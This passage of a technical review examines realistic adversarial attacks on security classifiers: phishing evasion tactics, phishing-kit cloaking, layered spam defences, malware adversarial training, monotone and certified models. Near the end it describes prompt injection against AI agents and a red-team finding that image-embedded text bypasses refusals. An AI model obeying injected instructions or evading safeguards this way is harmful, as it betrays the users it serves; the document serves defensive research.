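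In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues restricted their search to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most, which left 9,174 uncertain cases. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples, which took about 4,600 screenshots. The other 4,500 or so, about 98% of those viewed, differed from the detector's training data because of ordinary changes on the web, such as a company changing its logo.

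The researchers then examined the 100 candidates closely and counted the tactics.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
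| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because many pages combined tactics. Most of the tactics stop software from reading the company's name or recognising its logo. Phishers have used such tricks for decades, and none of them requires a gradient or even a query.

However, the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. If a page fooled the detector completely, the detector would have confidently labeled it harmless and no analyst would have seen it. Biggio and colleagues designed their gradient attack to push the score far past the threshold, so these records would miss a competent attack of that type, as well as the most successful simple tricks. The table therefore gives a good picture of what phishers try but can't reliably show what works best.

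Some changes are also hard or impossible to see in screenshots. A viewer would probably not notice a slight change to every pixel, and Montaruli and colleagues' changes to a page's HTML leave its appearance intact. Finally, the data cover only one company, one month and 40 imitated domains.

Even for the 100 pages, the researchers could not establish how the phishers came up with their changes, because a blurred logo looks the same whether someone guessed that it would work or ran an optimisation program. Apruzzese and colleagues think guessing is much more likely, because it takes little effort and is effective, but they write that they "cannot make such claims with certainty". On a 2023 slide, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

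### Four layers at Facebook

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, also describe how Facebook stops spam. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link has to get past four layers of defense.

| Layer | What it checks | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a script or bot is acting | Rapid, repeated requests, including most query attacks |
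| Access | Whether the sender obtained the right to post legitimately | Fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen access tokens |
| Activity | Whom the account contacts, what it does and how fast | Mass posting, fake engagement and data collection |
| Application | The content of the post | Nudity, hate speech and other banned content |

Research papers usually attack a content classifier, which is in the last layer. Facebook expects the earlier layers to remove most professional spam, leaving the content classifiers mainly with small-scale violations by real users.

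Very few people respond to any one spam post, so spammers have to post in bulk to make money. The first three layers work because bulk posting looks different from normal use. An image that fools the nudity classifier does not hide the bulk posting. Suppose each of the first three layers independently stops half of a spammer's posts. Only one post in eight would then reach the content classifier, so even a perfect adversarial example could not raise the spammer's success rate above 12.5%.

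The layers also make the feedback that a query attack depends on less reliable. A spammer whose post disappears does not know which layer caught it. A slightly suspicious score in the access layer may lead the activity layer to allow the account fewer posts, without any visible sign. A separate component then chooses whether to ban the user, remove the post, ask the user to solve a puzzle, or wait, so the same post can get different responses at different times.

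A decision-based attack relies on each answer reflecting the input just sent. If one answer in ten reflects something else, such as the account's history, a ten-step binary search gets ten correct answers only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time. The attacker can repeat each query to check the answer, but the automation layer checks for repeated queries. If the response comes hours later, the attacker also has to wait before choosing the next query.

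This account describes a design and gives no figures for how much spam gets through. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that a low-volume spammer who carefully imitates ordinary users can pass the activity layer. They expect such spammers to be rare, because a few posts earn too little to justify the work. That reasoning is weaker for someone who wants to harass one person or spread one false story, since a single post may be enough.

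Combining defences doesn't guarantee protection either. In a 2020 malware competition, the winning defence combined known signatures, machine learning and a component that tried to recognise attackers from their queries. It stopped 77% of the malware that the other contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their malicious programs past every detector, including that one, by embedding each program in another file.

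### What the research literature measures

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 of the 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences. Nearly 80% of the 88 tested a model without the other components of a working system, and 63% used images. Only 5%, or about four papers, tested malware, phishing or intrusion detection. That share is probably lower in machine learning research as a whole, since these were security conferences.

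Costs received more attention than realistic systems. About 57% of the papers measured a cost and another 16% mentioned one. The share that measured a cost rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in the next two years. Attack papers usually measured queries, and defence papers usually measured lost accuracy. The three papers that gave a price counted only expenses, such as a projector for a few hundred dollars or a few dollars in query fees. These papers can show that an attack is possible, but they don't measure the attacker's working time, so they offer almost no basis for predicting whether a criminal would choose it.

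### Phishing kits

Evidence about criminals' tools has grown since 2022. Many phishers use a phishing kit, a ready-made software package for setting up fake websites. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined the code of 1,300 kits that appeared between 2020 and 2023. A security company's daily feed supplied 732, and a public collection supplied most of the rest.

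The kits' evasion code mainly tries to recognise security scanners and researchers among visitors, then sends them an error message or redirects them to a harmless site. This practice is called cloaking.

| What the kit does | Kits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks visitors from listed internet addresses | 600 | 46.1% |
| Checks which browser or crawler the visitor claims to use | 439 | 33.8% |
| Looks up the visitor's internet provider and blocks some providers | 312 | 24.0% |
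| Copies the site to a new random path and sends visitors there | 140 | 10.7% |
| Has no evasion mechanism | 284 | 21.8% |

A kit can appear in several of the first four rows. The block lists include cloud companies, security firms and universities. For example, 412 kits blocked Google addresses, and 131 blocked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Much of this code is copied. Ousat and colleagues found identical sets of blocking files in 126 kits, and 276 kits had exactly the same program structure as another kit.

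Reuse on this scale suggests that most phishers put little work into evasion. It also makes their sites easier to detect, because a defender who recognises one kit can recognise its copies. But the collection contains only kits that somebody found, and Ousat and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated ones may have gone undetected. One kit can also run many websites, so the number of kits can differ from the number of attacks.

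### Why hiding works without fooling the model

Cloaking does not fit the definition of an adversarial example. Write $z_v$ for the page that a web server sends to visitor $v$, and $f$ for the detector. The operator calculates

$$f(z_{\text{scanner}}),$$

but the harm depends on $z_{\text{victim}}$, which the detector never receives. If the scanner gets an error message or a genuine shopping site, "harmless" is the correct label for that input. The model has made no mistake, yet the phishing page stays online.

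Adversarial training cannot help against cloaking, because it changes the classifier $f$ but not the input that $f$ receives. The phisher needs no queries, gradients or knowledge of the model. A kit that blocks every visitor from a university does lose potential victims among the students and staff. But copying a block list takes minutes, and the same list works against any detector that scans from the listed addresses.

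### How many pages hide

In *PhishLumos* (2026), Chiba, Nakano and Koide checked what automated web scanners had retrieved from 6,020 phishing addresses, drawn from 103 campaigns between January 2023 and March 2025. The data come from Japan's national computer emergency team, whose analysts verify reported phishing pages by hand. For 77.0% of the addresses, cloaking or an access error had kept the scanner from retrieving the phishing content. This share rose from 48.7% in 2023 to 95.4% in 2024.

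Cloaking and deceptive redirects account for about half of the 77%. The rest were pages that returned errors or could not be reached, and some of these may already have been offline. Pages from one campaign also tend to behave alike, so a few large campaigns could have changed the yearly figures considerably. It is safest to conclude that at least 39% of the addresses hid their content, though the true share may be much higher.

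Zhang, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *TraceScope*, distinguished pages that were offline from those that were only hidden from automated browsers, though in a small sample. Over two weeks in January and February, email security analysts at one organisation sent them 111 suspicious addresses, of which 40 were offline. Of the 71 live pages, 18 (25%) returned errors or timed out for a standard automated browser but opened normally for a person.

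The detection rates that Zhang and colleagues report imply that the 18 pages on which the automated browser failed were 12 of the 46 phishing pages (26%) and 6 of the 25 harmless ones (24%). Many legitimate sites also block automated visitors, so an operator who treated every blocked scan as a sign of phishing would raise many false alarms. Chiba and colleagues therefore use a blocked scan only as a reason to investigate further, for example by checking whether the site shares a server or a security certificate with known phishing sites.

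Hiding also wasn't the main reason detectors failed in the two-week trial, in which Zhang and colleagues tried three published detectors that rely on screenshots and logos. Each missed far more pages that it could process than pages it could not reach. Of the 34 phishing pages that the automated browser could open, the detectors recognised five, four and three. Analysts had picked these pages as suspicious, so they may have been harder than average, but a larger test on publicly reported phishing pages gave similar results. Sixteen of those pages had no logo or only a weak one, and the best detector caught two of them.

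Phishers were already leaving out the logo in the July 2022 records. The later samples are too small and too different to show a trend, but nothing in them suggests that phishers have had to abandon the simple methods.

### How open deployed models are

An attacker can use a research attack only if the target provides the access it requires. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how much access their systems give outsiders. About a third (32.8%) said outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to the data, model or outputs, and 7.4% let them submit inputs but not see the results. Another quarter did not answer all the relevant questions.

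The conditions for a white-box evasion attack existed in 4.1% of cases, and those for a black-box evasion attack in 34.6%. Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the fewest queries that each of 11 published black-box attacks had needed.

| Queries allowed or needed | Share of respondents | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
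| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on the range of query budgets that is rarest in practice. This overstates the mismatch between research and practice, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000 or has no limit. At least 24% of respondents described such a system. An attack that needed only a few queries would be possible on up to 44% of the systems described. Research on smaller budgets would therefore extend the threat considerably, but the existing attacks are still relevant.

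The survey covers AI systems of every kind, and only 13.7% of the respondents' companies were in cybersecurity. Security classifiers probably accept outsiders' inputs more often than the survey average and show them the results less often. A spam filter, for example, has to process whatever strangers send, while a factory can keep its demand forecasts to itself. The figures also don't cover what happens to someone whose queries look hostile. They depend on what respondents knew and were willing to report, have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and come mostly from Europe and North America.

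Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between respondents' knowledge of AI security and how open their systems were. Business needs may therefore explain many of the restrictions better than fear of attack does. A company that limits queries to save money could remove the limit when prices fall, without considering the attacks it had been preventing.

### Ordinary security first

Many practitioners give adversarial examples a low priority. In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief AI scientist at the antivirus company Sophos, said publicly that they were not his team's first concern. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce the discussion that followed, in which Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, asked why the company should prioritise this attack when many attacks that were more common already got through. In his view, the optimisation takes little effort compared with building a tool that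 produces many varied malicious files with no common feature a defender could recognise. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale.

Biggio replied that he and his colleagues wanted to show that some ways of building a detector are much less secure than others, and had never expected to defeat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues note that Berlin was thinking of mass campaigns, while researchers often study subtle, individual attacks. Berlin's bet is therefore little reassurance to someone targeted with a single carefully prepared file.

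Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the practitioners' view into a calculation. Hardening a model usually lowers its accuracy on normal inputs, and this loss may cost more than the attacks it prevents. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. A mistake on a normal input costs $c_n$, and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the hardened model errs on attacks no more often than on anything else. The two models then cost the same when

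$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = \big(c_n(1-p) + c_a p\big)(1-A+z).$$

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this reduces to $z = Ap$. When accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The added cost of training makes hardening even less attractive.

The result depends heavily on the cost of an attack. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same equation gives

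$$z = \frac{10 \times 0.01 \times 0.95}{0.99 + 10 \times 0.01} \approx 0.087,$$

so the company could accept a loss of almost nine percentage points. Raff and colleagues recognise that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. They also acknowledge that their estimates of how often attacks occur rest on judgement. The formula is a useful way to organise the decision, but it does not establish that most firms should decide against hardening.

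Raff and colleagues' practical advice is easier to defend. Many firms can reduce the risk more cheaply by requiring registration, adding hand-written rules, retraining regularly and checking a random sample of decisions. In one case they discuss, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained about $77 million. They recommend stronger proof of identity, such as in-person registration with a cryptographic key, instead of a more robust face classifier.

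They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, where attackers have more to gain. Products that attackers can take apart on their own computers are also especially vulnerable. People who had the antivirus product Cylance could work out which strings its list of trusted programs relied on and add them to malicious files, and the product then accepted those files. Raff and colleagues regard robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies for such products. These exceptions cover many security classifiers, so the advice for "most firms" applies least well to firms that sell or depend on malware and fraud detection.

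Professional red teamers also report a preference for simple methods. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team attacks the company's own products. It reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. In one test, a model that usually refused harmful written requests often complied when the same request appeared as text on an image. Gradient methods also usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. The team has direct experience of what works, but its members are Microsoft employees, and their report concerns generative AI more than security classifiers. The paper also cites the 100 phishing pages from July 2022 in support, so it is only partly independent evidence about criminals.

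### What the missing evidence can support

The records are good evidence that simple methods are common and often sufficient. Phishers blur logos, leave out names and copy block lists, and detectors miss many of the resulting pages. The records do not establish the stronger claim that attackers do not compute gradients, because such attacks would mostly have left no trace.

Even a perfect test of the 100 pages could have missed gradient-based attacks. If phishers had used gradients for 1% of all evasive pages, a random sample of 100 would contain no such page about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). No such test was done, and the sample left out the pages most likely to come from a strong attack.

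The claim also covers only attacks that use gradients. An attacker can instead search by trial and error. The evidence above doesn't rule this out, and such a search leaves no more trace in a finished page than using gradients does. The team that finished fourth in the 2021 phishing competition probably worked this way.

Attackers' methods also depend on the defences they currently face. A phisher who can hide from the scanner with a copied file has no reason to study the classifier behind it. If scanners became much harder to recognise, the classifier might be the next easiest target. Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort.

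Attackers already have easy access to some models, through published weights such as Magika's or antivirus products that anyone can run privately, and AI agents are reducing the work an attack takes. The July 2022 records and the 2023 survey are too early to show whether criminals have taken advantage of this.

Researchers could gather better evidence by taking pages that victims reported but the detector had confidently classified as harmless, and running each one through several unrelated detectors. A blurred logo should cause errors in most detectors that rely on logos, whereas a change optimised against one model might work only on that model and similar ones. This test could not prove how a phisher had made a page, and it might miss attackers who used several substitute models, but it would cover the attacks missing from existing records.

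## Whether defences tested in the laboratory hold against realistic attacks

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. The operator has to choose an attack to generate these examples, and realistic attacks are slow. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed a gradient attack on a malware classifier's features at 0.002 seconds per example. An attack that alters real programs and runs them in a sandbox took 45 seconds per example, so generating 1,500 examples would take 19 hours instead of 3 seconds. They therefore asked whether training on the faster attack's examples also protects a model against realistic attacks.

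### Cheap examples in three domains

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested classifiers for text, botnet traffic (traffic from computers that criminals control remotely) and Windows malware. In each domain, they hardened one copy of the classifier on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then ran the realistic attack against both. The table gives the share of altered inputs that each copy labelled correctly.

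| Task | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

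For text, the realistic attack replaces words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one changes single characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". Training the model on the character changes helped a little against the synonym attack, but using four times as many altered examples brought no further improvement. Training on synonym replacements helped much more, and it also worked against a second synonym attack that was not used in training.

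Whether an attack is realistic depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone who wants an inconspicuous sentence has reason to prefer synonyms to typing errors, because a proofreading tool caught 87% of the typing errors but only 7% of the synonyms. A spammer who writes "st4rt" for "start" does not mind looking odd. Whichever kind of change a real attacker would prefer, the text results show that training on one kind gives limited protection against another.

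In the botnet test, the attack that needed little computation was projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step gradient attack of the kind used on images. None of its examples satisfied the arithmetic rules of real traffic, such as total bytes equalling the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Training on them still protected the classifier completely against FENCE, an attack whose examples do satisfy such rules.

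This success is limited evidence of robustness to realistic attacks. FENCE also sets feature values and sends no packets, and elShehaby and Matrawy argue that an outsider can hardly control those values. The test counted only botnet traffic, so a model could score 100% partly by flagging more traffic as malicious. On the Rbot data, the detector's AUROC was only 63.5% (guessing gives 50%) both before and after training on PGD examples, so perfect robustness there is little evidence that a useful product would be robust.

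The malware test had the most realistic attack, a search that makes ten changes to a working program. Training on examples from three attacks that take little compute and alter the feature vector made almost no difference, although the examples from one of them obeyed all the known constraints on the features. Raising the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 didn't help either. Training on 1,500 programs altered by the search raised detection of such programs from 76.3% to 95.2%, and accuracy on ordinary files rose from 90.6% to 91.2%. The classifier was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the examples from PGD, one of the three feature-vector attacks, came from a neural network trained on the same data. That may have made them less useful, but the other two attacks needed no gradient and did no better.

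### Why the answer differs

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing where the two attacks move the same input. The first measure is the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The second, which they call aggressiveness, is the distance an attack moves an input $x$, relative to the distance from $x$ to the nearest correctly classified example $x^{nn}$ of the class the attacker wants:

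$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}.$$

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

The explanation is convincing for malware because PGD examples stay very close to the original file's features, while the altered programs are about 2,000 times as far away and in a different direction. A model trained to label PGD examples correctly therefore learns almost nothing about how to label the altered programs.

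The two measures, direction and distance, do not explain the other results. On both, the attacks on film reviews match each other better than the attacks on Neris traffic do, yet training on the unrealistic examples gave complete protection for Neris and very little for film reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that both botnet attacks rely mainly on one feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, and that synonym attacks reach parts of the model's internal space that typing errors do not. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and three domains are too few to test them.

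One practical recommendation is to try training on a small batch of examples that take little compute to generate, because if a few do not help, more will not. But checking whether they help requires a realistic attack, and an operator who has one can also train on its output.

### Training on changes that a program can make

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) found a way to avoid running every altered program. They hardened a model that a commercial antivirus product uses to classify sandbox reports. These reports list what a program did while it ran: the files and registry keys it touched, the commands it executed, the system functions it looked up, the services it started, and its mutexes (named locks that programs use to coordinate).

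The researchers first decided which entries in such a report an attacker could change without breaking the malware. An attacker can add entries of every kind, since a program can always do something extra, and can replace any entry except a system function, for example by renaming a file. The researchers ruled out removing entries, because that would usually mean rewriting the program.

A reinforcement-learning agent, which improves by trial and error, then attacked the model within these rules. At each step it chose an action (add an entry, replace the next one, or replace the one that mattered most to the model's verdict), which of the report's 13 sections to change, and what kind of text to insert. When the agent evaded the model or reached the limit on changes, the researchers added the altered report to a pool with its correct label. They then retrained the model on a mixture of this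 pool and the original reports, had the agent attack again, and repeated this cycle 15 times.

A model that resists the agent it trained against may still be vulnerable to a different one, so the researchers trained a new agent from scratch against the finished model and tested it on programs not used in training. The table shows the new agent's success rate against the model that separates malware from harmless software.

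| Training | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| On gradient-based examples | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| On the agent's examples | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Gradient-based training again did little to stop the attack, while training on feasible changes stopped it almost entirely without reducing accuracy. The paper says the final success rate is always zero, but its results show 1.6% with the larger limit. The average report has about 1,000 entries, so both limits are generous.

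Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that if the best possible agent succeeds with probability $1 - p$, the model resists the permitted changes with probability $p$. Training yields a good agent rather than the best possible one, so this guarantee does not apply, and the measured success rates of 0% and 1.6% are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

The agent edited reports instead of programs because each program needs 150 seconds in the sandbox. A training session with real programs would have taken about seven years on the researchers' equipment, compared with 45 hours for edited reports. The researchers confirmed by hand, on a few programs, that the changes were possible. Editing reports is sensible for a defender, who needs only reports that a real program could produce.

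The ban on removal is harder to accept because the paper names malware authors among the attackers, and they have the source code that removal requires. The malware also came from only three families, which the researchers chose because its malicious behaviour does not need an internet connection. The experiment shows that a model can learn to resist a well-defined set of changes, but that set may omit changes that real attackers can make.

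### Detectors that adapt to new malware

Malware changes over time, a problem known as concept drift, so many malware detectors need regular updates. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, hardened a detector that learns each month from a large stock of older labelled files and 500 recent ones. The detector converts each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. They updated it on one month's files and tested it on the next month's, for five months in 2024.

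The table shows how often two attacks, PGD and MalGuise, succeeded against models with different training. PGD has full access to the model and changes the image's pixels by up to 2/255 or 8/255. MalGuise changes the program file by redirecting some of its function calls through a new section, where it adds instructions that do nothing. It uses the detector's score to choose which calls to redirect.

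| Adversarial training | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | MalGuise | Malware detected without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD up to 2/255, old and new files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Protection did not carry over in either direction, or even fully to a stronger version of the same attack. Training on PGD perturbations of up to 8/255 reduced that attack's success rate to 12.1%, but the model then detected only 57.5% of ordinary malware.

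For an operator, the more important of the two failures is that training on PGD gave no protection against MalGuise. PGD's 100% success rate matters much less, because PGD alters nearly every pixel and the resulting images almost certainly match no working program. Li and colleagues recommend choosing a defence to suit the expected attack. For this detector, that favours MalGuise training on new files, which barely reduced ordinary detection.

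An attack success rate that counts only the malware a model originally caught can make a poor detector look robust. The model in the last row of the table has the lowest MalGuise success rate but is the worst detector. If the success rates applied to all malware, the untrained model would catch about 61% of files altered by MalGuise ($0.703 \times 0.871$), the model trained on new files 66%, and the model trained on old and new files 30%.

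Li and colleagues partly avoided this problem by attacking only files that all nine models in their study had detected. That makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves 54 to 541 files per test, and those are the most obvious malware. MalGuise would probably succeed more often on typical files. The rates also varied widely from month to month, so the difference between 12.9% and 13.8% is not meaningful.

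### Models that additions cannot fool

Adversarial training protects against attacks that resemble the examples used in training. A defender who knows that attackers can only add features can instead build a monotone model. Adding a feature never lowers such a model's harm score, so attackers cannot evade detection this way.

Biggio's toy spam filter is not monotone, because adding "campus" lowers the score by 4. Setting its two negative weights to zero makes it monotone, and harmless words then have no effect on the score. But the filter also starts blocking some legitimate mail. For example, a university announcement containing the words "winner", "year" and "university" scored 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 before the change, which let it pass, and scores 2 after it.

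Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to reduce this cost for Android malware. Their model, MalSets, receives an app as a set $S$ of text strings, such as permissions and function names. A text encoder and a small neural network $\phi$ turn each string $s$ into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, the model keeps only the largest number that any string in the app produces, and then adds up the results with weights that cannot be negative:

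$$f(S) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Adding a string can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged. Since no weight is negative, the score cannot fall, no matter how many strings the attacker adds or how much they know about the model.

Only the final weights must be non-negative, so the network $\phi$ can still learn complicated patterns, whereas a standard neural network that sums its inputs must avoid negative weights in every layer. The text encoder also lets MalSets use strings that did not exist when it was trained. Earlier detectors ignore these strings, which made up 85% of the distinct strings in the test period.

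Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them over 30 months. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught, and equals 100 for a perfect detector. The attacker knows the whole model and adds at most 100 pieces of code from harmless apps.

| Type of model | F1, unrestricted | F1, monotone | Attack success, unrestricted | Attack success, monotone |
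|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly measures how much the restrictions reduce detection performance. MalSets lost a fifth of its F1 score, the smallest relative loss of the four, and still did better than most of the unrestricted detectors.

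Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how common the attacks are. Herzog and colleagues also simulated an attacker who alters every malicious app, while analysts label some of the altered apps for the monthly updates. The unrestricted version then fell from 48.1 to 36.7, or to 30.3 if the attacker made the apps look harmless enough that analysts would not select them. MalSets stayed at 38.4, so it scored about 2 to 8 points higher than the unrestricted version when every malicious app was altered, but nearly 10 points lower when none were. An operator who sees few such attacks, or who can retrain quickly on the ones that occur, might reasonably prefer the unrestricted version.

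The guarantee no longer holds when attackers can remove or rewrite content. In the monotone spam filter, a message with "start" and "bang" disguised still scores 3, but one with all five suspicious words disguised scores 0 and gets through. Encrypting a tell-tale string in an app has the same effect, because the scanner finds a different string in its place. If the original string supplied the largest number in some position, the maximum for that position falls to the next largest number.

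Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their tests, though they acknowledge that both are feasible. They call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem. Adding features is certainly easier, and most published Android attacks do only that. But those attacks succeeded against models that additions could fool, and an attacker facing a monotone model has a strong reason to learn to rewrite the malware.

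### What a certificate rules out

A monotone model comes with a proof, as do the certified defences that researchers developed for images. A certificate states that a model's label stays the same for every input within some distance $r$ of a given one, usually in an $l_p$ norm. The most widely applicable method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top two labels win shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the votes, the certified $l_2$ distance is

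$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice, the method uses cautious estimates of the two shares. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, $r$ is about 0.32. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of about 1.5 steps out of 255 per value.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such a certificate does not establish security. The certified label is stable but may be wrong. A model that gives every input the same label would be certified on all of them. An adversarial example can also be certified, so an operator who receives a file with a certified "harmless" verdict cannot tell whether someone altered it beforehand. The certificate also covers only changes that are small in an $l_p$ norm. A rotated image can be far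 from the original in that norm, although a person sees the same object.

An attacker who can see a model's certificates learns where not to search, so operators should keep the certificates private. People who hear that a model has a "guarantee" may also neglect other protection.

A certificate is still useful, although these objections refute the claim that a certified model is secure. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label will not change if an attacker cannot exceed the certified distance. If a scanner correctly flags a known malicious file with a certificate of radius $r$, no attack that starts from that file and stays within $r$ can evade the scanner, including attacks not yet invented. Adversarial training cannot provide this guarantee, as the failure of PGD training against MalGuise shows. To avoid counting certificates for wrong labels, an operator can measure the share of known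 malicious files that a model both flags and certifies.

Attackers modifying malware have no reason to stay within $r$. Herzog and colleagues note that certificates for a program's raw bytes cover edits only up to a limited size, and an attacker can usually append more. The monotone guarantee is more useful here because it covers additions of any size, so attackers would have to remove the incriminating parts, which they find difficult.

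### Judging a defence by the cost it adds

Few defences stop every attack, so an operator also needs to know how much harder a defence makes the attacks that still succeed. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SecPO* for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The target is a language model rather than a security classifier, but the same measurement applies to both.

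The defence trains the model on strong attacks. For each training example, another language model makes 240 attempts to write a successful injection, and the defended model trains on the best one. Chen and colleagues also changed the training objective so that the model learns to respond as the original model would have without the injection. They then tested the model with three attack methods not used in training. The attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 92.6% for the best earlier defence of this kind. Protection carried over between attacks, probably because all of them search for persuasive text.

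A test allowed up to 800 attempts at each of 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Attacks succeeded on 81.3% of the combinations against the undefended model, 78.8% against the earlier defence and 8.8% against the new one. The successful attacks also required more resources. The table compares the new defence with a less protected version of the model.

| Cost of a successful attack | Less protected model | New defence |
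|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | $5.92 | $34.90 |
| Median cost | $2.56 | $13.20 |
| Mean queries | 109 | 227 |
| Median queries | 53 | 96 |

The mean query count rose almost sixfold, but it is based on only seven successful attacks against the new defence, and a few long searches pull it well above the median. It also excludes the queries used in failed attacks. The seven successes averaged 227 queries, or about 1,600 in total. If the other 73 searches each used all 800 queries allowed, they add 58,400, so the attacker needs about 8,600 queries per success. The same calculation gives roughly 300 for either the undefended model or the earlier defence. By this measure, the new defence raised the number of queries needed per success more than 25-fold, while the mean number of queries in successful attacks only doubled.

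An attacker who can recognise easy targets in advance would need fewer queries than average, while one who must succeed against a particular target may fail no matter how many queries they make. An evaluation should therefore report the success rate alongside the number of queries, including those made in failed searches.

Prices in dollars can also go out of date quickly. Chen and colleagues released a version of the attack that uses cheaper language models and costs less than $200 for all 80 cases, even if every search fails. Each search therefore costs less than $2.50 on average, under a tenth of the $34.90 that an average success cost with the more expensive models. If the cheaper attack also succeeded in seven cases, each success would cost less than $29, including the cost of the failures. Query counts are better for comparing defences over time because they don't depend on model prices.

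As in Dalvi and colleagues' game, whether an added cost deters attackers depends on what they stand to gain. Even $35 would deter a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message, but not someone who expects to steal a company's customer records.

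## How to design and report a realistic attack evaluation

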